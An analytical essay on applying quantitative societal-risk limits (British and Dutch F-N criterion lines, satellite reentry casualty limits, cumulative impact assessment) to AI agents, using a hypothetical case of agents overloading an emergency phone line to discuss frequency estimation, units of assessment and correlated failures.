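HSE's advice on building near hazardous plants suggests a better approach. HSE calculates the chance that a person receives a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas instead of estimating deaths, so it doesn't have to predict exactly who would die. According to the 1992 report, such a dose could kill susceptible people and would cause severe distress or injury to most others. An AI developer could agree on a "dangerous delay" with the ambulance service, perhaps ten minutes for a suspected heart attack, and let N be the number of patients who wait at least that much longer. If the flooded regional line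 delays 2,000 patients by this amount and ten of them die, the incident appears at 2,000 on the delay curve and at 10 on the death curve.

A threshold can also improve a curve for financial losses, because losing €200 is an annoyance to some households but leaves others unable to pay the rent. The developer could plot the total loss on one curve and the number of households that lose more than a week's income on another.

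Distress has no natural unit, so the developer has to define levels of severity, such as a bad day, several weeks of poor sleep, and an illness that needs treatment. *R-BED* expresses non-monetary harm as the probability of reaching a given level or worse, rather than as an average. If an agent sends false accusations about 1,000 employees and one of them has a breakdown, the average distress may look mild.

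Separate curves for each of these harms take longer to read than a single curve with every harm converted into deaths, but a single curve hides judgements about how the harms compare. Stanley and colleagues convert injuries at chemical plants by counting each as a tenth of a death. There is no comparable convention for a lost job or a delayed scan, and HSE said in 2001 that there were no generally agreed weights even for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person.

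The British and Dutch lines cover only deaths, so each new curve needs its own criterion. The developer could start from a risk that society already tolerates, as HSE did at Canvey Island. For example, an ambulance service could report how often 100 or more patients suffer a dangerous delay on the same day, and the developer could agree to keep its agent's contribution to a small fraction of that frequency. If the service is already failing, however, a limit based on its record would be too lenient.

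### Estimating how often AI accidents happen

The developer cannot wait long enough to test an estimate of one outage in 33,000 years. By a standard statistical rule, it would need about 100,000 years of operation without an outage to be 95% confident that the true frequency was no higher than this estimate.

Engineers deal with this by dividing an accident into steps that they can study separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do the same for AI with fault trees and event trees, diagrams that assign a probability to each step on the way to a harm. For the flooded regional line, the steps might be:

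1. The company releases four updates a year.
2. One update in 100 contains a fault that makes agents phone the emergency line.
3. The company's checks miss one such fault in 100.

Multiplying these figures gives 4 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0004 floods a year, the frequency in the example. The company can test the last figure by planting faults. If it planted 300 and its checks caught them all, it could be about 95% confident that the checks miss no more than 1 in 100 faults of that kind.

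Whether the agent meets the British limit depends on what share of faults the checks miss, and the company could easily get that number wrong. Real faults may be harder to catch than planted ones, because a fault subtle enough to get past the programmers may also get past the checks. If the checks miss one in ten rather than one in 100, the line floods 0.004 times a year, which puts the agent at about four times the limit at ten deaths.

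Much of the recent research concerns a different step, estimating the chance that a model produces a harmful output. Very small chances matter when a model is widely used. If each of the million agents performs 1,000 actions a year, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per action happens about once a year. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent after release. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), running the model repeatedly and counting failures is computationally infeasible for probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

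Researchers are developing more efficient ways to estimate how often rare failures occur. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws samples from a source that fails more often, then corrects each result for how likely the original model was to produce it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. As the model writes, the method shifts computing effort towards unfinished answers that the model's internal activity suggests are more likely to end in failure. In safety-related tests, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling. Such methods also need checking, since *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that one common simplifying assumption tends to make rare events look more likely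 than they are.

These techniques can improve one number in the chain, but they do not measure how often users will send the agent a dangerous request or how many extra calls the emergency line can handle.

The frequencies may also change. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an agent as having a small chance, h, of taking a harmful action at each step. The chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is then 1 − (1 − h)^T. If h is one in a million, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm. But there is little data on h, and it goes out of date, partly because attackers try to break the assumptions behind the estimate.

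Insurers have the same difficulty. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) bases the size of losses on scenarios because there is no systematic history of insurance claims for AI agents. It uses records of other losses, such as cyberattacks, to check how large a loss might be but not to estimate how often losses happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports signs that AI incidents are becoming less frequent for a given amount of use while the largest losses are growing. If so, a good record on small accidents is weak evidence about large ones. The case for relying on expected harm would also be weaker, because most of that harm could come from accidents that have never happened.

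### Curves for real AI systems

Nobody appears to have published an F-N curve for a real AI system. Koessler and colleagues include a generic diagram but do not apply it to a particular model. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the same two quantities, the frequency of catastrophic events and the size of the loss from each, but notes that analysts must first specify how large the losses might be once an event occurs.

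Some proposals for AI amount to a single point on such a graph. The objective that Buhl and colleagues sketched, at most a one in ten million chance a year of 1,000 or more deaths, is 100 times stricter than the British line and 100 times more lenient than the Dutch one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind. Its example of suitable wording is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit doesn't specify a number of victims, but even if the damage killed only one person, 10% a year would be ten times the British limit.

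A developer that draws a curve today should plot a range for each frequency. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors of chemical sites to treat their results as an indication rather than an exact value, and AI developers have less experience to draw on. The personal agent's estimated frequency at 200 deaths is 60% of the limit set by the British line, so the agent would fail if the true frequency were twice the estimate.

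When the range is this wide, changing the design may be more convincing than refining the estimate. The developer could route every emergency call through a separate program that lets no more than 20 agents call the line in any hour. If the program works, a faulty update can no longer cause the two largest accidents, whatever the model does. The developer would then have to estimate how often the program fails, but engineers can test a simple program far more thoroughly than the behaviour of a million agents.

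## Dividing a risk limit among many deployments

In the comparison with the British criterion line, the personal agent's million copies counted as one industrial site, and together they stayed below the line. If each copy had counted as a separate site, the company could have caused a million times as many accidents as one site is allowed and still passed. A risk limit therefore means little until someone specifies its unit of assessment, which is the thing the limit applies to.

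### What counts as one activity

HSE's criterion of 50 deaths applies to a "single major industrial activity", which HSE defines in a footnote as "an industrial activity from which risk is assessed as a whole". This definition is nearly circular, because the unit becomes whatever the assessor chooses to assess. HSE's examples therefore matter more than the definition. They include a chemical works under one company's control, but also a cross-country pipeline and a railway line that carries dangerous goods, so a single activity can stretch across a whole country.

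Even when it is clear which unit a risk limit applies to, the limit covers only the risk from that unit. Britain has roughly 1,400 major hazard sites. If each had an accident that killed 50 or more people once in 5,000 years, every site would just meet HSE's criterion, but the country would have such an accident about every three and a half years.

For AI, the unit could be one customer's deployment, one product, one model or one company's whole fleet. Suppose the company behind the personal agent sells four products built on two models. At 200 deaths, the British line permits each unit one accident in 20,000 years, so the company's total allowance depends on how many units it has:

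| Unit of assessment | Number of units | Permitted accidents with 200 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's copy of the agent | 1,000,000 | 50 a year |
| One product | 4 | 1 in 5,000 years |
| One model | 2 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| The company's whole fleet | 1 | 1 in 20,000 years |

One customer's copy is plainly the wrong unit for a risk limit, since a million copies can receive the same faulty update on the same day. The product, the model and the company's fleet are all defensible. Engineers usually test a product, but a company can present one product as several. A shared flaw is often in the model, but other firms may build on that model too, and no single firm sees all its uses. The fleet comes closest to HSE's idea of one company's control, but it leaves out flaws that the company shares with its competitors.

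### A limit for each satellite

Under a US government guideline in place since 2001, the risk that an object falling from orbit will kill or injure someone on the ground should be less than 1 in 10,000. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, applied that limit to each spacecraft separately.

Congress later asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the danger from constellations of thousands of satellites. The FAA answered in *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), using calculations it commissioned from the Aerospace Corporation. The corporation assumed that 12 constellations proposed by March 2021 would all be operating in 2035. They would have 54,902 satellites, compared with about 3,000 in low orbit in 2021. Each year, 9,800 satellites would fall back to Earth, and about 28,000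 hazardous fragments would survive the fall and cause 0.6 casualties on the ground. SpaceX's Starlink satellites would account for over 85% of the risk.

Yet the average satellite would comfortably meet its own limit of 1 in 10,000, because 0.6 casualties divided among 9,800 satellites is about 1 in 16,000 each. If every satellite used its full allowance, together they would cause about one casualty a year without any of them breaking the rules.

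The 2035 figure, 0.61 before rounding, is an expected number of casualties, but the FAA also describes it as a 61% chance that somebody dies. The chance of at least one casualty is about 46%, because some years would have two or more.

A limit on individual risk would not restrain the total either. Spread across eight billion people, 0.6 casualties a year is an annual risk of less than one in ten billion for each person. The FAA considered individual risk the better measure for casualties this rare, and about one casualty every two years worldwide may be acceptable given what satellites provide. But because the limit applied to each satellite separately, no regulator had occasion to decide whether that total was acceptable.

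The two agencies' powers made a collective limit harder to introduce. The FAA applied the same safety criteria to each launch however many launches a licence covered, although its environmental reviews did consider cumulative effects. It leaves matters that the FCC regulates to the FCC, and it has no authority over foreign companies that launch from abroad. If 50 of a constellation's satellites went up on American rockets and 50 on foreign ones, the FAA could deal with only the first 50. When the FCC asked for comments on a collective limit, operators of large constellations tended to prefer the limit per spacecraft, while other commenters preferred a cumulative one.

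SpaceX disputed the amount of debris. In a letter of 9 October 2023, it called the FAA's claims "preposterous, unjustified and inaccurate" and said its satellites burn up completely (Jones, 2023, *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt or kill people*). The FAA had already accepted that the rise in risk would be minimal if SpaceX was right, and it wanted a definitive evaluation. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell pointed out that more than 350 Starlink satellites had come down without any reports of debris on the ground. This gives SpaceX some support, but water covers 70% of the Earth, and few people would notice a small fragment in a forest. The Aerospace Corporation said it was working with SpaceX and others to review and update the data.

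Even a little surviving debris matters when many satellites fall. *Cow-culation* (Lawler, Bannister and Revell, 2026), an April Fools' paper about the danger to cattle, cites a serious calculation by Wright and colleagues. They estimated that if one piece survived from each of 30,000 Starlink satellites, the chance of a human casualty would be 20%. The chance per satellite would be only about 1 in 130,000, far below the limit.

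### What regulators have done since 2023

In 2023, the FAA proposed requiring launch companies to remove spent upper stages, the last sections of their rockets, from orbit within 25 years. It withdrew the proposal in January 2026 because it needed "further study", according to FOD News' *FAA Kills Proposed Rule Requiring Rocket Upper Stages to Deorbit*. In July, the FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules with a faster system based largely on applicants' own certifications. In the order, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the FCC also requests comments on further debris rules, but its questions concern collisions and tracking in orbit rather than casualties on the ground.

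In November, the FCC authorised a SpaceX constellation of up to one million orbiting data centres (SatNews, *FCC Authorizes SpaceX Starmind Constellation*, 2026). If each satellite had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a casualty, disposing of a million would cause 100 casualties on average. If they all burned up, there would be none, so the safety of the whole constellation could depend on that one engineering claim.

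Collisions in orbit raise the same problem of which unit to assess. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) criticises assessments of a single satellite that can no longer manoeuvre. It tested 16 whole constellations against a model of orbital stability and found that nine exceeded their critical size.

For aircraft, the FAA did for a time combine a limit on each flight with a limit on the total. *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk to Space Missions* (2024), an FAA order, allowed at most a 1 in 10 million chance that debris from a space mission would kill someone on a particular flight. The FAA also wanted to be 95% confident that no such accident would happen in 80 years, an average lifetime. The limit on the total follows in three steps:

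1. If accidents happen at random r times a year, the chance of none in 80 years is e^(−80r).
2. Setting this chance to 0.95 gives r = 0.00064, or one accident in about 1,560 years.
3. Dividing 0.00064 by the 1 in 10 million allowed per flight gives about 6,412 exposed flights in any 12 months.

The FAA removed this cap in a memo of 8 June 2026 (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*). The agency still keeps aircraft out of the most dangerous airspace. SpaceX hopes to launch its Starship rocket as many as 10,000 times a year by 2030. If ten times as many flights were exposed, each at the old individual limit, the average interval between fatal accidents would fall from 1,560 years to 156. No passenger would face a greater risk on any one flight, so a per-flight limit would still be met.

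### How Dutch engineers divide a national limit

Dutch engineers have a method that starts from the total and works down to the single site. The national criterion in TU Delft's chapter is:

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

Here, N is the number of people an activity kills nationwide in a year, not in one accident. E(N) is its expected value, and σ(N) is its standard deviation, which measures how much N varies from year to year. The factor k sets how heavily that variation counts, and its proposed value is 3. β is the policy factor from the Dutch limit on individual risk. An involuntary activity without benefits has a β of 0.01 and therefore a national limit of 1.

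The standard deviation makes rare, large accidents count for more. A system with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person and a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. If k is 3, the left side of the criterion is about 0.3 for the first system and 3 for the second.

To divide the national limit, suppose there are N_a independent sites, each with a small yearly chance p of an accident that kills exactly n people:

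1. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) for one site is p(1 − p)n², which is close to pn² when p is small. TU Delft's page misprints n² as n in this step, but its final formula is correct.
2. The variances of independent sites add up, so the national standard deviation is n√(N_a p).
3. If accidents are rare, E(N) is small compared with kσ(N), and the criterion becomes kn√(N_a p) ≤ 100β.
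4. Solving for p gives p ≤ C/n², where C = (100β/(k√N_a))².

The resulting criterion line for one site has a slope of −2. For β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, which gives the Dutch line for hazardous plants. The approximation in the third step is poor for accidents that kill one person but good for those that kill about ten or more, which is where Dutch authorities normally start to apply the line.

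The match with the existing line depends on the choice of β. TU Delft gives β as 0.01 for factories when it discusses individual risk, and that value would make the line nine times stricter. The method is still useful because the formula includes the number of sites. If that number doubles, C halves, and each site has to become safer to keep the national risk within the same limit. Neither HSE's criterion nor the American limit per satellite tightens as the number of sites or satellites grows.

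### When one flaw makes every site fail

The second step assumes that the sites fail independently. With a common-cause failure, there is instead a single accident, with probability p, that kills N_a × n people. The standard deviation becomes N_a n√p, so N_a replaces √N_a in the formula:

C = (100β/(kN_a))²

For the same 1,000 sites, C falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, so each site's permitted accident frequency becomes a thousand times lower, even though the site itself has not changed.

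Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two sites. When accidents are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second site fails if the first one does. By the standard formula for the variance of a sum, the developer has to divide the limit for independent sites by 1 + (N_a − 1)ρ. With 1,000 sites and a ρ of only 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so a developer who says that its deployments are "mostly independent" may be leaving out most of the risk.

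Independence is a fair assumption for chemical plants in different cities, where a leak at one rarely causes a leak at another. It is more doubtful for floods, because one storm can threaten several dikes on the same coast. TU Delft applies the formula to about 100 Dutch dike rings, the areas that dikes and high ground protect, and gets a C of 0.11 with β at 0.1. If a single storm breached all 100 rings, the correct value would be 0.0011. Copies of an AI agent are more alike than any two dikes, and a faulty update can reach all of them within hours.

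### Twenty companies and one emergency line

Suppose 20 companies each sell an agent like the personal agent to a million users in the same country, with the same accident frequencies. Each company meets the British line. Its agents cause a national outage of the emergency line 0.00003 times a year, and the British line permits 0.00005.

If the outages are independent, the 20 companies together cause 0.0006 a year, which is 12 times what the British line permits for one site at 200 deaths. Their combined rate is nearly nine times the limit at ten deaths and 11 times the limit at one death. To bring the group within the line at 200 deaths, each company would have to make its outages 12 times rarer, or about one in 400,000 years.

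Now suppose that all 20 agents use one flawed model and cause the outage together. If the deaths add up, one accident kills 4,000 people and happens 0.00003 times a year. The British line normally stops at 1,000 deaths, but if extended to 4,000 it would allow 0.0000025 accidents a year. The companies' accident rate is again 12 times the limit.

| National outages caused by 20 companies | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
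|---|---|---|
| Deaths per accident | 200 | 4,000 |
| Accidents per year | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Times over the British line (slope −1) | 12 | 12 |
| Times over the Dutch line (slope −2) | 24,000 | 480,000 |
| Dutch national criterion, with a limit of 1 | 15 | 66 |

A slope of −1, as on the British line, gives the same result for independent failures at 20 companies as for a flaw they all share. Independent failures multiply the frequency by 20, while a shared flaw multiplies the deaths by 20 and so lowers the permitted frequency by the same factor. On the Dutch line, the shared flaw lowers the permitted frequency by a factor of 400, which makes it 20 times worse than independent failures. The national criterion also separates the two cases, and it has the advantage of applying to the whole country, whereas using either line here means applying a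 limit meant for one site to 20 companies.

A slope of −1 has advantages for AI, but it gives no extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. A country might reasonably fear the deaths from losing every agent and its emergency line at once more than the same number of deaths spread over many years. A developer that uses the British slope should therefore add a stress scenario in which every product built on the same model fails together.

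The figure of 4,000 is also only a rough guess. Once one company's agents have overloaded an emergency line, calls from the other 19 companies' agents might add few deaths unless they prolong the outage. But a line with more capacity might withstand the extra calls from any one company's agents and still fail under calls from all 20, in which case no single company's safety case would show the accident.

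### How often different models make the same mistake

Companies that use different models may still have correlated failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this on two public leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models, and on 20 models that assessed CVs. When two models both got a leaderboard question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time on a question with four options.

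Some of the agreement has an obvious cause. Two of Meta's Llama models, one based on a close relative of the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A company that buys from two suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

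*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an October 2026 test. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. A company that has several models check an agent's action before it phones the emergency line could have the same problem, because the checkers may share the agent's mistake.

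None of these percentages can be used as ρ in the Dutch formula, because they describe which wrong answer models choose once they are wrong, while ρ describes how likely a second company's agents are to cause an accident when the first company's do. The same misconception may also affect two agents in different weeks, or the agents may have different safeguards. The studies give developers a reason not to assume independence by default, but a developer still has to estimate ρ from its own system, for instance by giving the same faulty instruction to agents built on several models and counting how many act on it.

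Failures in different deployments can have a common cause even when the models differ. Irregular's faulty test environment, for example, affected three developers with different models. Twenty agents with unrelated models could likewise share a cloud provider or the software that places their phone calls.

### Choosing the unit and sharing out the limit

A developer should apply the limit to its whole fleet, the largest unit that it controls. It should look for anything that could make several products in the fleet fail together, and count such a joint failure as one accident. If it also supplies its model to other companies, its safety case should estimate what one flaw would do across all of their products, because each customer sees only its own. The developer can state the total risk in expected deaths, which do not depend on how it groups its products.

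Dividing a limit among companies is harder. The FAA listed some of the difficulties with an annual limit for satellites. A regulator could allocate the risk to whoever applies first, or split it equally. An equal split would require everyone to apply at the start of the year. The regulator could use a rolling average. It would also have to decide whether to count a satellite's risk in the year it launches or the year it falls, which may be hard to predict.

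Allocating the risk limit first come, first served among the 20 agent companies would leave nothing for a twenty-first, even if its agent was the safest. Equal shares would give a company with 10,000 users as much as one with ten million, and would reward any company that split in two. Shares in proportion to users avoid both problems, but each user's share shrinks as the market grows, so an agent that passed last year could fail this year without having changed. That is awkward for the developer, but the Dutch formula works the same way, and if the shares didn't shrink, the people who depend on the emergency line would face more risk with every new company.

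Until a regulator allocates shares, each developer has to choose its own share and state it in the safety case. If all 20 companies assumed they could use half of the national limit, together they would use ten times the limit. A reviewer who sees only one case could not detect this, but could ask the developer how many other companies it had assumed and how its argument would change if there were twice as many.

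## Adding up effects across operators

Each of the 20 companies that shared the emergency line could count its own agents' calls but had to guess at everybody else's. In cumulative impact assessment, a method from environmental planning, the assessor instead starts by choosing something that could be harmed, such as a river's fish or the time callers spend on a phone line, and works back to everything that affects it.

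Dams show why planners need such a method. Suppose each of ten dams on a river lets 90% of migrating fish past. Each dam's own assessment would show a 10% loss, but only about 35% of the fish get past all ten. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, therefore assesses hydropower across whole river basins, including dams not yet built. IFC has worked on such assessments in Laos, Myanmar, Nepal and Pakistan.

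### The six steps

IFC's *Good Practice Handbook on Cumulative Impact Assessment and Management* (2013) sets out six steps for private companies. Take an invented public phone line that gives a city's residents medical advice. It can handle 100 calls an hour and receives 80. The steps would go like this:

1. Choose the valued components, and set boundaries in space and time. A valued component is the person, service or resource whose condition the assessment follows. Here it is the average time a call takes, waiting included. The area is the whole city, wherever the operators of AI agents sell their products, and the period should be long enough to include agents that companies have announced but not launched.
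2. List the other activities and outside pressures that affect the component. These include every operator whose agents phone the line, the residents who phone it themselves, a bad flu season and any cut in staff.
3. Establish the baseline, which is the component's present condition and how it has changed. Before any agents phoned the line, a call took 3 minutes on average.
4. Assess the combined effect of everything on the list.
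5. Compare the total with a threshold beyond which the component is in unacceptable condition. Suppose the city sets this at 6 minutes.
6. Manage the total jointly with the others who contribute to it, and monitor the result.

The fifth step differs most from an ordinary risk assessment. A small addition can be significant if the component is already close to its threshold, and a much larger one may not matter if the component is far from it.

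A company could still bias the result in the first step by choosing the number of calls answered as the valued component. Its agents would then seem to improve the service, because the line would answer more calls. IFC advises developers to involve stakeholders as early as possible and to record the reasoning behind each important decision, with as much technical evidence as they can. A reviewer could then ask why the company had counted answered calls when the residents cared about how long they waited.

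### Ten operators on one phone line

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time a caller spends on the line, from joining the queue to the end of the call:

average time in minutes = 60 / (calls the line can handle per hour − calls it receives per hour)

With 80 calls an hour, the average is 60/20, or 3 minutes. One operator's agents add 1.5 calls an hour, which raises the average to 60/18.5, or 3.24 minutes. Few callers would notice the extra 15 seconds, but ten such operators bring the line to 95 calls an hour and the average to 12 minutes.

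| Operators | Calls per hour | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 3 minutes |
| 1 | 81.5 | 3.24 minutes |
| 5 | 87.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| 7 | 90.5 | 6.3 minutes |
| 10 | 95 | 12 minutes |
| 13 | 99.5 | 2 hours |
| 14 | 101 | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

If each of the ten operators measured its own effect on the line without the other nine, the separate increases in delay would add up to 2.4 minutes. The actual increase is 9 minutes, because delay grows faster as the line's spare capacity shrinks, and together the operators use up three-quarters of that capacity. The seventh operator pushes the delay over the city's 6-minute threshold, although its agents make no more calls than the first operator's.

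Working backwards from the crowded line gives the opposite error. If any one of the ten operators withdrew, the average would fall from 12 minutes to 9.2. Ten such savings add up to almost 28 minutes, three times the real increase. Since the operators add identical loads, each one's fair share is 0.9 minutes, but no operator can work that out without knowing about the other nine.

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate and that one handler takes them in order. Call lengths vary randomly, following an exponential distribution with an average of 36 seconds. The formula also assumes that nobody hangs up and that the line has run long enough for the average to settle. The example further assumes that every call from an agent adds to the total number of calls.

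Some of these assumptions matter little. If the line had ten handlers who each spent six minutes on a call, its total capacity would be the same, and the ten operators would still raise the average wait for an answer from 1.2 minutes to 9.9. If every call on the original line lasted exactly 36 seconds, the wait would be half as long but would still grow almost fivefold.

Other assumptions could change the result a great deal. If most of the agents' calls replace calls that their users would have made anyway, the line may be hardly any busier, so a developer should check this first. But agents that redial whenever they can't get through would add to the load, and agents that all phone at nine in the morning would cause a much longer queue than you would expect from the hourly average.

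### How marginal-risk baselines hide the growth

Many AI developers assess marginal risk, the risk a new system adds to a baseline, such as the risk from models already available. The result depends on which baseline they choose, a problem Alaga and Chen examine in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025).

Suppose the city admits any new operator whose agents lengthen the average call by no more than 30%, compared with the average on the day it applies. All ten operators pass, though the tenth barely does, and calls end up taking four times as long as before. If 100 smaller operators shared the same extra load, each would lengthen the average by no more than about 3%, but calls would still take four times as long. This happens because each new operator is compared with an average that already includes the delay earlier operators caused.

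A fixed baseline of 3 minutes solves the problem only if the assessor compares the total with it. The operators who each reported an increase of 0.24 minutes also used a fixed baseline, but they missed the growth because each left out the effects of the other nine.

There is still a good argument for looking at marginal risk. A company deciding whether to release a model controls only what its own release would add. If people can already download equally dangerous models, withholding one more may protect nobody. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones, provided the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

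That argument helps one company decide what to do, but it does not show whether the total risk is tolerable. Suppose two companies' agents could each overwhelm the advice line alone. Neither company adds risk compared with a baseline that includes the other's agents, so both could pass while no resident could get through. A safety case that reports marginal risk should therefore also give the service's condition without any agents, its condition now, and its expected condition with every known and planned agent.

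### The US definition and its removal

Environmental lawyers have long argued about how much of other people's activity an assessment should include. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects before they approve it. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, wrote regulations implementing the law and defined a cumulative impact as the effect of the proposed action added to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever undertakes them.

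CEQ added that such an impact can come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions, which describes the ten operators well. Opponents of a project could sue if an agency had overlooked such an impact. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* covers these lawsuits.

In July 2020, CEQ replaced the definition with a narrower one that, according to *The Legal Framework of the National Environmental Policy Act*, no longer referred to direct, indirect or cumulative effects. It restored those terms in April 2022, under a new president. According to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, CEQ removed all of its NEPA regulations in February 2025, after another change of president, saying it had no authority to issue binding ones. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing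 Regulations* (2026) made the removal final in January.

Each federal agency now follows its own procedures. CEQ has also told agencies that NEPA's text never uses the term "cumulative effects", and in June 2026 it withdrew 18 guidance memos, the oldest from 1976. An assessor can still sensibly use the 1978 definition to set a boundary, but no government-wide regulation requires it.

### Oil from Surrey and a railway in Utah

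Two recent rulings concern the related question of how far an assessment must follow the indirect effects of a single project. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) concerned a project to extract oil from six wells over 20 years. The county council had approved it after considering only the greenhouse gases released at the site. Sarah Finch, a local resident, argued that the council should also have considered the emissions from burning the oil elsewhere.

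The court agreed with Finch by three votes to two. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, saw this as a question of causation with only one reasonable answer. Both sides accepted that somebody would inevitably burn the oil, and that an established method could estimate the emissions. The law set no geographical limit on the effects an assessment had to cover. Refining left the oil's basic nature and intended use unchanged, so it did not break the causal connection.

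A lower court had worried that the same logic would make a steelworks account for the exhaust from every car made with its steel. The UK Supreme Court replied that steel has many possible uses, so an assessor might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate was possible. Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that central government should deal with downstream emissions through national policy, and that it was inappropriate for a local council to base practical decisions on its own views about them.

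The US Supreme Court gave agencies much more freedom in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved a railway of about 85 miles to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Board's environmental statement was more than 3,600 pages long (Howe, *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*), but it did not consider in detail the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court threw out the approval for that reason, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0.

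The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) describes two lines of reasoning among the justices. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts should defer to an agency that draws a reasonable "manageable line" around the project it is reviewing. An agency does not have to study another project merely because it is foreseeable or would not happen without the railway. The wells and refineries were separate projects that other companies would start, and the Board had no authority over them. Howe reports that Kavanaugh also complained that fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer statements, making projects slower and more expensive.

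Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, reasoned more narrowly that an agency need not study an effect that could not change its decision. A railway has to accept freight whatever it contains, so the Board could not lawfully have refused permission because of the oil.

The Congressional Research Service says the majority's approach may depart from the traditional concern with cumulative impacts. Courts had also stopped agencies from splitting a project into pieces to avoid a fuller assessment. Soon after the ruling, CEQ issued non-binding guidance under which agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*.

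Congress has since amended NEPA itself. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) announced on 3 December that the president had signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) explains that the bill, as introduced in September, would have required agencies to exclude effects that were speculative, separate in time or place, or related to other existing or future projects. This wording is stricter than *Seven County*, which allows agencies to leave out such effects but does not forbid considering them. An earlier House bill contained a similar prohibition.

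### What the rulings imply for a model developer

Neither ruling applies to AI safety cases, but a developer can use the judges' reasoning. Suppose one company developed the model behind all ten operators' agents, which make 15 calls an hour between them. If the operators bought the model to make phone calls, the reasoning in *Finch* suggests its developer should count those calls, because they are practically certain to happen and easy to estimate. The same reasoning would apply if an operator trained the model further for medical calls, because that would be more like refining oil than building a car.

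The developer of a general-purpose model could reply that its product is more like steel. This excuse is weak if the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer processes every request and could estimate how many lead to a phone call. It is stronger if the developer has published the model's weights and can't see how people use them.

Under the majority's reasoning in *Seven County*, the developer could leave out the operators' agents because they are separate projects that other companies started. But the justices were deferring to a public agency with relevant expertise, whereas an AI developer has a commercial interest in leaving harms out of its safety case. Reviewers therefore have little reason to defer to the developer in the same way.

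Sotomayor's reasoning suggests that the assessment should include the calls. A phone company that has to connect every call may be in the same position as the railway, but a model developer can refuse customers, restrict what they do and limit how many calls their agents make. The effect on the line could change the developer's decision, so the assessment should cover it.

Lord Sales's objection is harder to answer, because a developer is badly placed to decide how long a city's residents should wait for medical advice, much as a county council is to make climate policy. A public body should set the threshold. But it would need to know how many calls the agents make, so the developer should still count them.

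These comparisons have two limits. Both rulings concern the wider effects of a single project, so they do not require ten unrelated operators to add up their calls, as the 1978 definition would. Environmental assessments also only inform a decision, whereas a safety case compares the harm with a limit and can fail. Surrey could have counted the emissions from the oil and still approved the wells.

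### What to do when no operator sees the whole load

An operator that accepts all this still does not know how many calls its competitors' agents make. Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk assessment should specify its context, including downstream uses and broader social and economic conditions, but a company cannot specify figures that its rivals keep secret. The advice line's staff can see the total number of calls, but they may not know which callers are agents or which companies run them. The volunteers who found agents' posts on public websites had the same problem.

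Shared reporting would fill part of this gap. Each operator could tell a neutral body how many calls its agents make to each public service, and the body could publish the totals. The neutral body is useful because competitors who exchange detailed figures directly may break competition law. With the total, each operator could calculate that calls take 12 minutes, rather than report an increase of 0.24 minutes. But knowing that the line is nearly full doesn't give an operator a strong reason to make fewer calls, because it gets the benefit of its own calls while other callers bear most of the delay.

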